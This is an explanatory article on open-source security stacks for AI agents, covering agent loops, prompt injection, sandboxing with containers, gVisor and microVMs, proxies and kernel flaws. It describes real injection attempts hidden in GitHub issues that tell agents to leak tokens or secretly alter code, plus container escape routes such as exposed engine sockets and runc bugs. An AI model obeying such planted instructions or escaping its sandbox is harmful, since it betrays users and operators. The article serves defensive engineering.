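# Open-source security stacks for AI agents: containers, proxies and infrastructure-as-code

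## What an agent needs from a machine, and the tools reused to contain it

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model picks an action, receives the result and picks again until the task is finished. Agents now run commands, install software, change files and call services with real credentials, and hostile text they read along the way can redirect them. Most of the tools engineers use to contain agents predate them. Containers and virtual machines limit what a program can touch, proxies control what it can contact, and infrastructure-as-code puts those limits into files that people can review.

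### The loop and the harness

A language model only turns text into more text. The program around it, called the harness, runs the tools. As the programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, the harness lists the available tools in the text it sends to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness extracts it, runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back, because the model keeps no memory between requests. Most coding agents have a dozen or more tools, the most powerful of which run arbitrary code or terminal commands.

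Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, works this way too. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request to add a diagram to a project's README, its introductory file. The model calls the shell tool to print the file, and the harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the prompt for the next reply. One request can lead to hundreds of such calls. Codex also adds a message describing its sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact. The message lists the folders the model may write to and states whether it has network access, but the machine has to enforce these limits.

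### Prompt injection

Anything a tool returns, such as a web page, a log or a bug report, enters the same stream of text as the user's instructions, and models cannot reliably tell the two apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in something the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Willison (2025) recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

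Database programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but nobody has found an equally reliable separation for language models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre believes prompt injection will remain a residual risk that no product fully removes, The Record reported. OpenAI wrote much the same in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and compared the problem to scams. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) supports the comparison, describing the most effective real attacks as increasingly close to social engineering. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases will find little to flag in an attack worded as a plausible request.

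How often injection works depends heavily on the model. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted 56 kinds of attack in the files, terminal output and other material that agents met during 40 realistic tasks. Across 19 models, the attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% for the most resistant model to 41.9% for the least. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are older than today's best, so the average is a poor guide to current frontier systems. On a subset chosen for its high attack success, stronger instructions in the prompt cut the rate from 58.2% to 14.3%.

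### A failing test and a hostile issue

Consider an ordinary job. A company maintains a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, and asks a coding agent to fix a test that has started to fail. The agent needs four things:

- a package index, the public server from which it downloads the libraries the test depends on;
- a model service, where the language model itself runs;
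- a repository token, a secret string that lets its holder read and change the project's code;
- a way to hand back its changes, usually a pull request, which is a proposed edit that people review before they accept it.

It also reads the project's issues, the bug reports that anyone with an account can file. An attacker wrote one of them.

An agent can't do its job without network access, credentials and a way to return its work, but an attacker can exploit each of these. Real attempts exist for all three. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but that an agent receives in full. One attempt used network access. A hidden passage in an issue on OpenAI's Codex project told the agent that labels issues to contact an outside address and print part of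 its environment, where programs often keep secrets. Another targeted credentials, with a comment in an ordinary-looking bug report on Google's Gemini CLI telling the agent to encode its GitHub token and store it under an innocuous name, so that a later step might publish it. A third targeted the returned work, through a feature request in a small game bot's repository that also told the agent to give the requester a million points and keep that part secret during review.

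Taking away the dangerous tool does not help much, because it is often the only tool the agent has. Nguyen and colleagues let their agents act only by running one shell command per turn, and the agents used these commands to edit files, install packages, use version control and contact servers. Without a shell, an agent cannot run a failing test. The limits therefore have to apply to what a command can reach while it runs.

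Attacks of this sort are rare so far. Nakibly and Babo confirmed 43 in issues and pull requests, about one per 3.3 million items, of which 19 sought the agent's secrets. Of the 43, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's workflow files. When the researchers replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Stripping the hidden comments before the model saw them reduced compliance to zero. The search covered only hidden text, so the count excludes attacks written in plain view, such as a persuasive bug report.

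### Untrusted input, sensitive access and a way out

Injection does the most damage when the agent has something worth stealing and a way to send it. Willison names three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. His example is GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for agents to find and call tools. That one server could read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests, so an attacker could post an issue that made the agent copy private material into public view. Levi later reported in *GitLost* a similar leak from GitHub's Agentic Workflows, where an outsider's issue in a public repository extracted data from the same organisation's private repositories.

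Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the observation into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should not run without supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's version because it also covers an agent that deletes a database without sending any data out.

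The failing-test job has all three properties, since the issue is untrusted, the token is sensitive, and the pull request changes state. Meta's own coding example avoids this by giving up A: it filters everything the agent reads by author. That suits an internal codebase, but a public project would lose bug reports from strangers. Its remaining options are to weaken B, by keeping the token where the agent cannot read it, and C, by restricting network access and having a reviewer check the changes. Meta also concedes that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes, and that a person who approves warnings without reading them defeats it.

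### Granting the attacker the agent

The stack assumes a worse case than any of these figures require. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security design for agents on Kubernetes (software that runs containers across many machines), states the assumption as "we grant the attacker the agent". Once an injection succeeds, the attacker chooses every tool call and argument, and each control must still hold. Red Hat, the Linux company, likewise advises engineers to treat it as certain that the agent will be compromised.

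These controls do not depend on how well a particular model resists persuasion, which varied more than tenfold across the models in *INFUSE*. They may look excessive when attacks appear in only one in 3.3 million items, but they also protect against mistakes. A read-only disk stops an agent from deleting the wrong directory by accident, just as it stops one that an attacker has redirected.

The assumption moves trust to other parts of the system. Podala Narasimha's design still relies on the operating system's kernel, the container software, the gateway, the policy engines and the identity provider. Together these form the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the rest to be secure. His paper argues for the design but reports no measurements.

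Two principles follow, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Least privilege means that a program gets only the access its task requires. For the failing test, that means a token for one repository rather than the whole company. Complete mediation means that every access passes a check, with no path around it. A proxy that a program can bypass by opening its own connection violates this principle, however good the proxy's rules are. Neither principle determines whether a permitted action is wise. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) observes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder has authority to take.

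### Four tools built for other jobs

A **container** is a group of processes with its own view of files, network and users. Operators adopted containers to run many services on one server without conflicts, and to ship a program with the libraries it needs. An agent's container can hold the project and little else, with a read-only system disk and no direct network connection. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains this configuration option by option. All containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape.

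An **outbound proxy** is a program through which all of a sandbox's outgoing connections must pass. In the 1990s, companies and universities ran such proxies to let people behind a firewall reach the web and to serve everyone from one stored copy of a popular page. For an agent, the proxy checks each destination against an allowlist of permitted addresses and refuses all others, so the agent can reach the package index but not the attacker's server. The proxy can also add the real key to outgoing requests, so that the agent never holds it.

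A **reverse proxy** sits in front of a service, checks incoming requests and passes them on. Website operators use reverse proxies to spread visitors over several machines and to handle encryption in one place. In an agent stack, the service is often a set of tools. A reverse proxy that parses tool calls is a tool gateway, and it can allow or refuse each call based on the tool's name and arguments. Red Hat points out that an agent cannot call a shell tool through the gateway if the gateway has no route to it.

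**Infrastructure-as-code** means describing machines, networks and permissions in versioned files that software then applies. The practice developed because large numbers of servers were hard to keep alike when administrators set up each one by hand. When a sandbox's limits are written in these files, a colleague can review a change that gives an agent access to a new network destination, and software can rebuild the same sandbox for every task.

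### Where the harness runs

The harness can run inside the sandbox, or it can run outside and send only tool calls in. Chase (2026), in *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, calls these arrangements "agent in sandbox" and "sandbox as tool".

Anthropic's deployment guide puts all of Claude Code, its coding agent, inside a container. One boundary then covers the harness and every command it starts, which is why Red Hat recommends this setup for developers' laptops and automated build systems, where the host holds credentials that the agent should never see. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* lists three drawbacks: the container must start before the model can begin work, code runs right beside the credentials, and the run is lost if the container dies. A proxy that adds keys from outside the container addresses the credential problem, but not the other two.

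When the harness runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox can be disposable. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* leaves the loop, the approvals and the run's records with the harness, and gives the sandbox the work on files and commands. For the failing test, the sandbox no longer needs a connection to the model service, since the harness makes those calls. The weak point is any tool that runs outside the sandbox. Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Red Hat therefore treats running a harness on a company's own systems, with full access to its credentials, as a starting point that should be improved on. Red Hat is promoting a sandboxing product, but the exposure it describes is real, because a redirected model can still request any tool that such a harness offers.

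### What counts as open source, and the parts in order

Open-source licences let anyone read, change and redistribute the code. Many products in this field are only partly open source. Codex CLI has an open harness but normally calls closed OpenAI models. Docker's container engine is open, but its desktop application is commercial. HashiCorp moved Terraform, a leading infrastructure-as-code tool, to a more restrictive licence in 2023, and other developers continued the open version as OpenTofu. Red Hat sells supported products built on open projects such as Kata Containers. For containment, the code that enforces limits is the most important part to keep open, because outsiders can then inspect what they rely on. A stack that is open source in this sense can include a closed model or a paid management console.

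From the agent's own processes outward, the parts divide the failing-test job as follows.

| Part | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Containers and operating-system restrictions | Which files and system functions the test run can use |
| User-space kernels and microVMs (small, fast-starting virtual machines) | What separates hostile code from the host's kernel |
| Outbound proxies | Whether a connection may go to the package index, or anywhere else |
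| Credential handling | Where the repository token is kept |
| Reverse proxies and tool gateways | Which requests reach the agent, its tools and its model |
| Sandboxes and policies as code | Who can change the limits, and who sees the change |
| Return path and logs | How the fix leaves the sandbox, and what record remains |

Tests and incidents show how well these parts have contained agents. The parts do not address harm done through permitted actions, such as a pull request that fixes a test but also adds a backdoor.

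## Containers and operating-system restrictions on one shared kernel

A Linux container is built from several separate kernel restrictions rather than a single feature. When an engineer starts a container with Docker, Docker calls a small program, usually runc, which sets up these restrictions and then launches the container's first process under them. Docker, Podman and Kubernetes all use runc by default, according to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025). Because the restrictions are separate, an engineer can leave one out without noticing, and the container will still start and look normal.

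### What happens when a container starts

Namespaces control what a process can see. In the failing-test job, a mount namespace lets the test run see the project's files and the image's libraries, but not the developer's home directory. A process namespace hides the host's other programs, so hostile code in the test can't kill them or read their memory. A network namespace starts with no outside connection, and the engine then normally adds one.

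Control groups limit the memory, processor time and number of processes a container can use. The kernel counts the total for everything in the container, and refuses requests or kills processes that exceed a limit. If a test keeps starting copies of itself, only its own run fails.

Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into capabilities. One capability lets a process reconfigure the network, and another lets it mount disks and do many unrelated things. Docker removes most capabilities by default but leaves about a dozen, none of which an ordinary test suite needs.

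Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. The kernel checks each call against a list before running it. According to Anthropic, Docker's default list blocks about 44 of more than 300 calls. A custom list can block more. The filter keeps the test run away from rarely used parts of the kernel, where a bug may have gone unnoticed for years.

The kernel ordinarily treats root inside a container as root on the host, so code that breaks out has full control of the machine (Kubernetes, 2026). A user namespace maps user IDs so that root inside the container is an unprivileged user on the host. Kubernetes made this setting stable in version 1.36, in April 2026, ten years after it was first proposed. It was delayed for a long time because the software had to change the owner of every file on an attached disk, which could make startup very slow. Newer kernels translate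 ownership when they attach the disk. Operators still have to enable the mapping by adding `hostUsers: false` to each workload.

Finally, the container gets its own root filesystem. The engine stacks the image's read-only layers, which containers from the same image share, and puts a writable layer on top. An injected command could replace the container's copy of Git with a doctored version in that top layer, and the agent would use the doctored version for the rest of the session.

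### A hardened configuration

Docker applies only some of these restrictions by default. Anthropic's deployment guide gives a stricter startup command. The table below lists that command's main settings and two things to avoid: sharing the host's network and exposing the container engine's socket (the local connection programs use to send the engine commands).

| Setting | What goes wrong without it |
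|---|---|
| `--user 1000:1000` | The test runs as root, so a breakout starts with root's powers unless the engine maps users |
| `--read-only` | An injected command can replace the tools that later commands rely on |
| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | Programs that the image marks to run as root, such as `sudo`, can turn an ordinary process into a root one |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | A process that becomes root can forge network packets and take over other users' files in the container |
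| `--memory 2g`, `--cpus 2`, `--pids-limit 100` | One runaway test can starve every other job on the machine |
| `--network none`, never `--network host` | The agent can open its own connections and bypass the proxy; on the host's network it can also reach services meant only for local use, such as a development database |
| No mount of `/var/run/docker.sock` | The agent can tell the engine to start a second container with the host's whole disk attached |

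Engineers often have a decent reason to break the rule in the last row. Some test suites start a database in its own container, and mounting the engine's socket is the quickest way to make that work. But Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that access to this socket effectively gives access to the host. The restrictions in the other rows don't help, because the engine runs as root outside the container and carries out the requests itself.

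Running the container as user ID 1000 also carries a risk, because the first human user on many Linux machines has the same ID, and a process that escapes the container could run with the developer's own permissions. The guide lists user mapping as an additional option, which requires changing the container engine's configuration.

A configuration this strict also breaks legitimate work, which tempts busy engineers to delete the settings responsible. The published command mounts the project read-only, which suits an agent that reviews code but not one that has to fix a test. For fixing tests, the guide suggests a temporary workspace in memory or an overlay, which collects the agent's changes in a separate layer for someone to inspect. The command also forbids running programs from the temporary directories, so a test that compiles a program in `/tmp` and runs it there will fail. A large parallel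 test suite can exceed the limit of 100 processes. The agent also cannot reach the package index until the operator mounts a socket that leads to the outbound proxy.

### Sandboxes without containers

A developer may want an agent to use the compilers and libraries already installed on their laptop, without building a container image for every project. The operating system can restrict a single command without a container.

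On Linux, bubblewrap is a small program that sets up namespaces for one command, with no engine running in the background. It can give the command access to the existing disk, with everything read-only except the project. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, lets a program give up its own access to chosen files, and neither it nor anything it starts can get that access back. On macOS, Apple's Seatbelt restricts programs by enforcing a profile of rules that the calling program supplies. All three apply their limits to child processes, so a package's installation script runs under the same rules as the command that fetched it.

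OpenAI's Codex has changed how it sandboxes the agent on Linux. In November 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reported that Landlock guarded files and seccomp blocked the network. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) still listed that pair in April 2026, but OpenAI's *Sandbox* now tells Linux users to install bubblewrap first. One advantage of the change, shown in Mintlify-hosted documentation of the Codex code, is that bubblewrap can make the project writable and then mount the `.git` folder inside it as read-only again. Git runs scripts stored in that folder at events such as a commit, so an agent able to write there could plant one for the developer to trigger later, outside the sandbox.

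Codex applies its sandbox by default. In the usual mode, `workspace-write`, it can read files, edit the project and run routine commands, with the network off. Other modes forbid all writes or remove the limits. Vaughan also lists an `external-sandbox` mode for build systems that already run Codex in a container. This mode enforces nothing itself, so anyone who selects it without that container has no file or network limits.

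Anthropic's equivalent is sandbox-runtime, an open-source package that Claude Code uses and that can also wrap other programs. It uses bubblewrap or Seatbelt to restrict file access and routes all network traffic through a proxy that checks domain names. Anthropic's guide rates its isolation as "good (secure defaults)" and that of Docker containers as "setup dependent".

The default read limits are looser than that label suggests. Commands can write only to the working directory, but they can read the whole computer apart from a few denied directories. A hostile test could therefore read the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and only the network limit would stop it from sending them out. Anthropic says a sandbox needs both kinds of limit, because hostile code could send out stolen files if the network were open, and could alter the system to regain network access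 if files were unprotected. A developer can remove much of the risk by blocking reads of the home directory except for the project folder.

Claude Code's sandbox has other openings that a team should know about before relying on it:

- It covers shell commands and whatever they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead.
- If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes it stop instead.
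- When a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside. The user has to approve, unless an administrator has turned the option off.
- Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox. The documentation suggests running Docker commands outside it, which brings back the problem of the engine's socket.
- On Linux, blocking local sockets in general takes a seccomp filter that Anthropic offers as an optional extra.

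Running one sandbox inside another is also awkward. Bubblewrap needs to create user namespaces, which an ordinary Docker container may not permit. Claude Code has a setting that gets around this, but Anthropic says it weakens security considerably and recommends it only where something else provides the isolation. Ubuntu 24.04 restricts user namespaces on the host itself because they expose more of the kernel to unprivileged programs, which Ubuntu's developers consider risky in general use. Both companies' instructions therefore include a step that grants bubblewrap an exception.

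### Fewer permission prompts

Before Claude Code had a sandbox, it asked users to approve most commands. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing had cut these prompts by 84% "in our internal usage". Anthropic did not say how many users or what period the figure covered, or how it made the comparison. Its *How we contain Claude across products* repeated the figure in May 2026 without these details. Anthropic's own developers may not be typical users, and their projects may fit the default limits unusually well.

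In the sandbox's automatic mode, any command that can run within the limits does so without asking for permission, so the 84% drop in prompts mostly reflects how many commands fit within those limits. The figure measures convenience and would be the same even if the sandbox failed to enforce its restrictions.

The link to safety is indirect. Users approved about 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's usage data, and the company found that they paid less attention as they saw more prompts. A check that people nearly always approve is weak, so it is sensible to replace most of these prompts with a limit that the kernel enforces every time. Users might also read the remaining prompts more carefully, but the 84% figure doesn't show whether they do.

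### When the shared kernel or the runtime fails

The kernel enforces namespaces, capabilities, seccomp and Landlock, so an attacker who takes control of the shared kernel can switch them off for every container on the machine. Adding more containers doesn't protect against this. The container runtime is another shared weak point because it usually runs as root on the host while setting up the restrictions.

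In November 2025, researchers disclosed three flaws in the container runtime runc. Each could let a container write to sensitive kernel settings on the host and break out completely. Aleksa Sarai, who maintains runc, released fixed versions on 5 November with an advisory that Polatel (2025) quotes on the oss-sec mailing list. Ubuntu announced its fixes in *USN-7851-1* (2025), which is dated 4 November.

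To use these flaws, an attacker had to influence how a container started, through a malicious image or unusual mount settings. In the failing-test job, an agent confined to a running container, with no access to the engine, could not do this. But a Dockerfile, the instructions Docker follows to build an image, can contain mount settings. If the agent edited the project's Dockerfile and an automated build system then built it, the attack would have run on the build machine, which may have had weaker protection than the agent's sandbox.

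CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) describes a flaw, public since 29 April, in kernels going back to 2017. It let any ordinary user change the in-memory copy of any file they could read. Linux keeps one such copy for the whole machine, so Docker (2026) warned that a change made in one container was visible to the host and to other containers built on the same image layers. If two agents working for different customers ran from the same image on one machine, an attacker could have used the first agent to alter a program that the second also ran.

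Most of the hardened settings would not have prevented this. Non-root users could exploit the flaw without any capabilities. A read-only root filesystem would not have helped, because the file on disk never changed. The ban on new privileges would have blocked the most direct way to become root inside the container, but not the changes to shared files. A stricter seccomp profile could have helped, since Docker's default profile allowed access to the faulty part of the kernel.

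The exploit became public before many distributions had a fix ready. On 27 May, Docker listed kernel patches for Debian and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, but not yet for Ubuntu. In the meantime, Docker used seccomp to block the faulty interface in version 29.4.2 of its engine. A seccomp filter can read the numbers in a system call but not data elsewhere in memory. One old call keeps its details there, so Docker had to block that call entirely, which cut off networking for many 32-bit programs. Version 29.4.3 lifted that block and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, which check an action when the kernel carries it out, whichever call requested it. Hosts that run neither still needed the kernel patch to be fully protected.

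Copy Fail was one of several similar kernel flaws. The security firm Theori found it with an AI tool after about an hour of scanning, InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) reported, and a researcher disclosed a related flaw on 7 May. By early July, UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* had nine entries. All nine had public exploit code and patches, and attackers were using two of them. An operator who runs hostile code in ordinary containers has to be able to update host kernels within days, and sometimes has to wait for a patch. A virtual machine, which has its own kernel, would have confined a Copy Fail attack to that machine, according to the CERT Coordination Center.

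### What rootless operation gains

The user mapping in Kubernetes 1.36 protects the host from the workload, but the software that starts workloads still runs as root. Rootless mode, an option that moved to beta in version 1.37, runs that software, including the container runtime, as an ordinary user.

A breakout then lands in an unprivileged account, and the attacker can't hide by altering the host's kernel, boot loader or firmware. Kubernetes gives five examples of flaws, from 2022 to 2026 and across four components, that once let a breakout take full control of the host. One of them is among the runc flaws of November 2025. The project also suggests that a developer can create a separate account on a machine and run both a coding agent and a test cluster in it. A breakout would still expose everything the account owns, including any repository token stored there.

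Rootless mode does not protect against kernel flaws, according to the same announcement. Exploiting Copy Fail, for example, required only an ordinary user's access, which an attacker has after breaking out of a rootless container. The announcement therefore recommends using seccomp as well. Upgrading alone does not make a cluster rootless, because an administrator has to create the user namespace first.

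The drawbacks of rootless containers are mostly compatibility problems. When the container engine Podman runs without root, it needs a reserved range of user IDs for each account. It also can't enforce resource limits on systems with the older version of control groups, so those systems lose the protection against runaway tests. Red Hat notes that images with files owned by user IDs above 65,536 don't fit the default mapping. Rootless containers also can't create device files, which a few programs expect to do.

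### The case for hardened containers

Engineers who stay with containers usually give speed as their first reason. A container's system calls go straight to the host's kernel, so a test suite that opens thousands of small files runs at close to normal speed. Anthropic's guide rates the overhead of containers as low and the overhead of gVisor and virtual machines as higher.

Familiarity is about as important, because a team that already ships its software in containers has the images, the build system and people who can diagnose a failure at short notice. Tools for agents build on this existing setup. Eclipse Enclave, an open-source project, starts Claude Code, Codex or another agent in its own Docker container with a single command, gives it access only to the folders the user chooses and sends its traffic through a filtering gateway.

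Machine-learning projects have a more specific reason to use containers, because their tests need graphics processors. A container can use the card through the host's existing driver, while a virtual machine usually needs the whole card to itself or special support from the manufacturer. Sharing the driver adds risk, because the agent's code can then reach a large and complicated piece of software that runs inside the host's kernel.

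Their main argument is that misconfiguration is the more common fault. They think an agent is far more likely to find a mounted engine socket or a home directory full of keys than to have a working kernel exploit, so effort is better spent on the settings than on a second kernel. Some evidence supports this. CNCF judged the runc flaws much less dangerous for teams that use controlled, vetted images. Anthropic reports that seccomp, gVisor and the virtual-machine software have been dependable across its products, while a proxy it built itself failed. But neither organization reports how often each kind of fault occurs, and nine kernel flaws in one spring and summer make a working exploit seem less unusual than it once did.

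The argument also works against containers to some extent. If wrong settings are the main danger, a team should prefer a sandbox that is safe by default over one whose safety depends on seven correct lines. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) thinks ready-made sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a developer's own machine, and reserves elaborate layered systems for riskier work such as testing a model's hacking skills. That seems right for the failing test, because on a promptly patched machine that holds only this project, a hardened container risks little beyond the project itself. If the same container ran on a server shared with other customers, all of them would depend on one kernel.

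## User-space kernels and virtual machines

To avoid making every customer on a server depend on one kernel, an operator can put a second kernel between the agent and the host. gVisor, which began at Google, is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Either makes escape harder than from a plain container, but adds overhead that depends heavily on what the agent is doing.

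### One system call, three routes

Suppose the failing test opens a configuration file. The test program can't read the disk directly, so it requests the file from a kernel through a system call.

In a plain container, a system call to open a file goes straight to the host's kernel. The kernel checks the call against the seccomp list, looks up the file in the container's view of the disk and returns the result. A bug in the kernel code that handles any permitted call can be enough to let a program escape the container.

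gVisor puts a program called the Sentry in between. The Sentry intercepts the call and handles it with its own versions of Linux's file systems, networking and memory management, written in Go, a language that prevents most memory-corruption bugs. As Docker explains, the Sentry turns to the host only when it has to, for example to read the actual disk, and then makes a heavily filtered call. A helper process, the Gofer, passes file requests on. An attacker has to take over the Sentry first, and then break the host's kernel with only the calls that the Sentry may make.

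In a microVM, the call goes to the guest kernel, a copy of Linux that serves only this sandbox. If the file isn't already in the virtual machine's memory, the guest kernel requests it from a virtual disk. The virtual machine monitor, a program on the host, provides that disk by reading the data through the host's kernel and passing it to the guest. An attacker who compromises the guest kernel controls a machine that contains only the sandbox. To escape, the attacker needs another flaw in the monitor, KVM (the part of Linux that runs virtual machines) or the processor.

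Firecracker and libkrun are two such monitors. Amazon built Firecracker for its serverless computing service. Kata Containers works with several monitors and runs ordinary container images inside microVMs, so Kubernetes can manage them like any other container.

| Design | What an attacker must break | What must work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain container | The host's kernel, or the runtime while it sets up the container | Host kernel, container runtime |
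| gVisor | The Sentry, then the host's kernel through a short list of calls | Sentry, Gofer, their filters, host kernel |
| MicroVM | The guest kernel in most cases, then the monitor or KVM | Monitor, KVM, host kernel, the processor's virtualisation features |

The host's kernel stays in the trusted computing base throughout, but hostile code can reach much less of it. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products on one Linux server. Firecracker's filter let the monitor make 55 different system calls to the host, and gVisor's let the Sentry make 84, while Docker's default container profile allows about 360. The monitor in microsandbox, a microVM product that uses libkrun, ran without a filter, so an attacker who took over the monitor could try any system call the host offers.

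Some comparisons rank gVisor below virtual machines. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) does so because the host's kernel still handles some of gVisor's calls. That reason is incomplete, since a microVM's monitor also makes calls to that kernel.

The record of published flaws is mixed as well. In the two years to May 2026, runc had four, all of which allowed some form of escape. gVisor had three, none of which allowed an escape. Firecracker had two, and both crossed the boundary. One let a guest write outside the memory meant for a virtual device, though nobody had published a complete attack. The other was in the jailer, a program that confines the Firecracker process. A narrow interface limits the code an attacker can reach, but that code can still have bugs.

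libkrun had no published flaws at all, which is weak evidence of safety. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of it and no public fuzzing, the automated practice of feeding a program malformed input until something breaks. Of the five engines, only gVisor had a continuous fuzzer with public results.

The Linux kernel itself has had far more flaws, roughly 3,500 over the same two years, and a second kernel helps most against these. A microVM confines a flaw like Copy Fail to its guest kernel, and gVisor mostly avoids such flaws because the Sentry doesn't forward the calls involved.

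### Start-up time

Firecracker's engineers reported in 2020 that it could start running an application in under 125 milliseconds. More recently, Pillar Security's *your ai agent will run untrusted code now what* gives about 150 milliseconds for E2B, a hosting service for agent sandboxes that uses Firecracker, and about 90 for Daytona, a rival that used containers. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, estimates that a model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply, so a user would hardly notice the difference.

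Fast starts usually rely on a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already booted. *Aquifer* (2026) explains that operators need snapshots because each new virtual machine requires its own virtual processors, disks and network devices, whereas Linux can copy a running process with little work by sharing its memory. *Nanvix* (2026) reports that its research operating system starts about 100 times faster than Firecracker booting Linux from scratch, and 6 to 11 times faster than gVisor and a similar specialised system. By those figures, gVisor starts in roughly a tenth of the time a full boot takes. Nanvix did not have a similar lead over Firecracker with snapshots.

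The program inside a sandbox often takes longer to start than the sandbox itself. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) describes an earlier comparison by Moebius and colleagues, in which starting an application on Node.js, a common but heavy JavaScript runtime, added much more overhead than starting any of the sandboxes. For the failing test, downloading the project's libraries would take even longer.

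Start-up time matters if every command gets a fresh sandbox. *Sandlock* (2026) points out that the machinery of a container or microVM is out of proportion to a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. It promotes a lighter alternative built on the host's kernel, which gives up the second kernel that a microVM provides. A team can avoid most of the start-up delay by keeping one microVM for the whole job and deleting it at the end.

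### Memory

The monitor needs little memory, less than 5 MB according to Firecracker's original report. Most of the waste comes from the guest. The host can reuse memory that a program in a container frees, but a guest kernel tends to keep freed memory, often as a file cache, because it gets no signal that the host is running short.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes this problem on the sandbox platform of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. About 90% of its sandboxes, containers and microVMs alike, used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. DeepSeek could therefore run many sandboxes on one machine, but the memory held by idle microVMs limited how many.

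Researchers are finding ways to return this memory sooner. *ParaCell* (2026) measured how much more memory the host had set aside than the guest was using while Claude Code fixed real software bugs. The excess averaged 15.9% with HyperAlloc, an existing technique, and 0.4% with ParaCell's own design. Operators can't assume that today's products will match ParaCell's result, but it suggests that much of the overhead is avoidable.

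Reserving memory can prevent slowdowns when workloads share a host. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a memory-heavy program alongside up to seven demanding workloads on the same host. Ordinary containers slowed down as they competed for the same lock in the host's kernel. Firecracker was unaffected because its guests had already received their memory and managed it themselves.

### Slowdown by kind of work

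Arithmetic runs at close to full speed in all three designs because the processor executes those instructions directly. The designs differ when a program needs a kernel.

gVisor is slowest on work that makes many system calls. Each call has to leave the test program and enter the Sentry, which may then make calls of its own to the host. Switching between programs costs more than the ordinary switch into a kernel, and the cost recurs every time. A test that spends a minute multiplying matrices barely notices. A package installation that opens 50,000 small files pays 50,000 times.

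A 2019 study of gVisor by Young and colleagues found simple system calls at least 2.2 times slower than in ordinary containers, and opening and closing a file on an external file system 216 times slower. gVisor's developers have since reworked how it handles files, so those figures are out of date. *Caging the Agents* puts the current overhead at about 20 to 40% for reading files in sequence, plus 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection. It calls this acceptable because its agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. That reasoning holds for an agent that mostly calls web services, but a coding agent may run a test suite for ten minutes between replies, and the overhead is greater for opening thousands of small files than for sequential reading.

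Memory-heavy programs also run slower, because gVisor has to translate memory addresses twice, once from the program to the Sentry and once from the Sentry to the host. Some programs don't work at all, because the Sentry doesn't implement every Linux system call. *Sandlock* singles out build tools as prone to this problem, so a team should test its own build before choosing gVisor.

A microVM handles ordinary system calls inside the guest at near-normal speed. It slows down when data crosses the guest's boundary through a virtual disk or network card. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) tested a web server and found Kata slower than runc at almost every file size. Most coding jobs move less data than a busy web server, and the data they reuse stays in the guest's memory.

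Graphics cards are hard to use in microVMs because monitors like Firecracker stay small by emulating very few devices, and they don't emulate graphics cards. Other monitors can assign a physical card to one virtual machine, which runs the manufacturer's driver itself. The card writes directly into the guest's memory, so the host has to keep that memory in place and can't easily reclaim it or save a snapshot. gVisor instead forwards calls to Nvidia's driver on the host. This lets several sandboxes share a card, but it exposes the host's driver much as ordinary containers do.

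### Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox, E2B and Kata

| Product | Boundary | Where it runs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | MicroVM | Developer's computer or Docker's cloud | Closed |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | Developer's computer, company servers or its own cloud | Open runtime |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | E2B's cloud or company servers | Open |
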